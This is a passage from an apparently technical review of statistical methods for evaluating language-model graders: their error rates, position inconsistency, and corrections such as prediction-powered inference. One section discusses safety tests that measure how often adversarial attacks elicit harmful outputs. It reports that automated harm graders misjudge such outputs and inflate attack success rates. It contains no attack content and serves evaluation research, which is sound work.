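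Rubric-based grading can fail to penalize some faults. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu) altered answers from two rubric-based benchmarks and found that negating sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench (a steeper slope means that the score falls faster as the alterations increase). Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and it often took alterations to more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by 25%. A rubric may have no criterion for relevance, so this small effect is not necessarily a grader error. Either way, if typing errors in the question made a model ramble, its score might hardly change.

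*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the largest difference in error rates, which was between two models' answers to the same questions. It measures s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large had an s − f of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma 4 31B, the other grader, had values of 0.53 and 0.18. On mathematics questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The biology results show that error rates measured on one set of answers may be wrong for another, even when the questions are the same. They don't show how large the change would be in a robustness test, because two models usually differ more in style than one model does before and after a typing error.

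### When the answers are close in quality

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on easy and hard comparisons. Its benchmark, SAGE (unrelated to the altered questions of the same name above), has 650 questions with six answers each. The answers come from six models of clearly different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which a grader's verdict was inconsistent when the order of the answers changed.

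| Grader | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

The paper's abstract says that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the full results support that only for Gemini. The human figures come from 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and do not show that one person is less consistent than Gemini.

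A pairwise robustness test resembles the hard version because one model writes both answers. The difficulty of grading also changes with the perturbation. A mild typing error may produce two answers of nearly equal quality, while a garbled question may produce one good answer and one useless one. If the tester counts inconsistent verdicts as ties, a severe perturbation will produce fewer ties partly because the answers are easier to compare.

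Feng and colleagues found that writing a rubric once for each question and using it for every pair of answers reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. This suggests that graders otherwise apply different standards to different pairs. Combining the verdicts of several models also helped a little, but having copies of one model debate the answers usually increased inconsistency.

### Graders in safety tests

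Safety researchers measure robustness by how often an adversarial attack, an input designed to defeat a model's safeguards, leads to a harmful output. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) checked the graders in such tests against 6,642 human labels for outputs from four open models under five test conditions. People rated each output from 1 to 5 by how far it complied with a harmful request, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

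They then took 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right half the time. Under one test condition, the accuracy of a grader released with HarmBench ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs to 58% on Gemma 27B's. Another grader, JailJudge, gave a score instead of a verdict. Depending on the condition, it scored a harmful Llama output above a harmless one in only 48% to 64% of random pairs. Choosing a different cut-off could not fix that, because the scores barely separated the two groups.

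These figures describe the graders' accuracy only on outputs that one automatic grader had already flagged as harmful. To save effort, the researchers labelled only those outputs. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests and the first grader flags the other 100 outputs. A second grader that recognised every refusal but was right on only 55 of the flagged outputs would be 95.5% accurate overall and 55% accurate on the labelled outputs.

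The paper also appears to swap two percentages. It describes 1,437 outputs (78%) as harmful and 5,205 (22%) as harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts are probably right, because a balanced sample of 2,746 needs 1,373 harmful outputs and 1,373 harmless ones. If so, people judged only 22% of the flagged outputs to be harmful.

These errors can greatly inflate the reported success of attacks. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for them by multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. If a grader reports success on 60% of requests and people confirm 40% of its flags, the corrected rate is 24%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. The method doesn't count harmful outputs that the grader missed, because people checked only the outputs it flagged.

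False flags also accumulate in tests that count a request as a success if the grader flags any of several outputs. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless outputs, if its errors are independent. Good answers that the grader wrongly fails accumulate in the same way in tests that require a good answer under every wording.

On some kinds of request, the graders were almost unanimous but mostly wrong, so agreement between them was not a reliable guide to accuracy. Keeping only the 41 kinds of request on which graders did best raised their average accuracy from less than 60% to 70%. Part of that gain may be due to chance, because the researchers used the same accuracy figures to choose the 41 kinds and to measure the gain.

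### Correcting for known error rates

If a tester knows s and f, the formula at the start of this section gives the true pass rate:

p = (measured pass rate − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. People label a sample of answers as good or bad, and the tester estimates s and f by comparing the grader's verdicts with those labels.

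The correction works as follows for the more lenient grader in the opening example:

1. For the original answers, (0.79 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.80.
2. For the perturbed answers, (0.755 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.70.
3. The corrected drop is 10 points, while the uncorrected one was 3.5.

The second step uses the value of f measured on the perturbed answers. A tester who had labelled only original answers would use 0.15 again and get (0.755 − 0.15) / 0.80, or 75.6%, for a drop of 4.4 points. For the stricter grader, correcting with the original error rates gives a drop of 18.8 points, which is further from the true drop of 10 than the uncorrected 15.

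Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid even if the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as s and f stay the same. In a robustness test, however, the perturbation may change s or f.

On Fiedler's biology questions, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. This correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. Dividing by s − f magnifies small errors in the estimates when s − f is close to zero.

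Fiedler recommends reporting s, f and s − f with intervals, and checking whether s − f differs between the models being compared. Equal values of s − f are not enough, because s and f can shift together. If a perturbation lowered s from 0.95 to 0.85 and f from 0.15 to 0.05, s − f would stay at 0.80, but the measured pass rate would fall by 10 points even if the model's performance did not change.

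### Combining human labels with grader scores

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make the estimate more precise:

estimated pass rate = people's pass rate on the labelled answers + w × (grader's pass rate on all answers − grader's pass rate on the labelled answers).

The weight w is larger when the grader's verdicts follow people's more closely. Suppose people pass 72% of a labelled sample of perturbed answers. The grader passes 77% of that sample but only 75.5% of all the perturbed answers, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many good answers by chance. With w = 1, the estimate is 72 − 1.5 = 70.5%. With a useless grader, w would be close to zero and the estimate would be about 72%, the human figure.

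The method allows s and f to differ between the two conditions, but it requires a random labelled sample from each. If the tester labels only original answers and, with w = 1, applies the same adjustment to both pass rates, the adjustment cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. In the opening example with constant errors, the drop would still be 8 points instead of 10.

According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found prediction-powered inference more precise than the direct correction for pass-or-fail verdicts. Prediction-powered inference also did better on the biology questions, where it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead. But it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true value was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded that value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different estimator,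 one version of which lets a grader's error rates differ between groups of outputs. In a robustness test, original and perturbed answers would be natural groups.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they reproduce any bias that people have against answers to garbled questions.

### How much labelling a grader can save

A tester with enough human labels to correct a grader could instead ignore the grader and average the labels. Lee and colleagues compared these options for the same number of labels, assuming that the grader could mark an unlimited number of further answers. If s and 1 − f are equal and half of the answers are good, the direct correction is more precise than averaging the labels only when both exceed about 0.85. On Chatbot Arena preferences, none of seven graders was good enough for the correction to be more precise, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.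 GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

The opening example shows how small the saving can be. The table covers the case where the grader becomes more lenient on perturbed answers and the labelled samples for the two conditions come from different questions. It gives the 95% margin of error for the estimated drop of 10 points, and the number of labels needed to reduce it to 3 points.

| Method | Margin with 200 labels per condition (points) | Labels per condition for a margin of 3 points |
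|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 8.4 | 1,580 |
| Direct correction | 7.9 | 1,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.7 | 730 |

The direct correction saves little because it is slightly less precise than the labels alone for the perturbed answers, where the grader is less accurate. Prediction-powered inference saves a little over half of the labels. With the best choice of w and an unlimited supply of graded answers, the share of labels it still needs is

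1 − r²,

where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. In this example, r² is 0.62 for the original answers and 0.48 for the perturbed ones. Saving 90% of the labels would require an r² of 0.9, or a correlation of about 0.95. More graded answers can't overcome this limit, because they reduce only the part of the uncertainty that the grader's verdicts can explain. Labelling answers to the same questions in both conditions should reduce all three margins, since difficult questions tend to lower both pass rates.

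Checking whether the grader's errors have changed also takes many labels. With 200 labels per condition, about 40 of the original answers and 60 of the perturbed ones would be bad, and only these bad answers can be used to estimate f. Even if f doubled from 0.15 to 0.30, a test at the 5% level would detect the change less than half the time.
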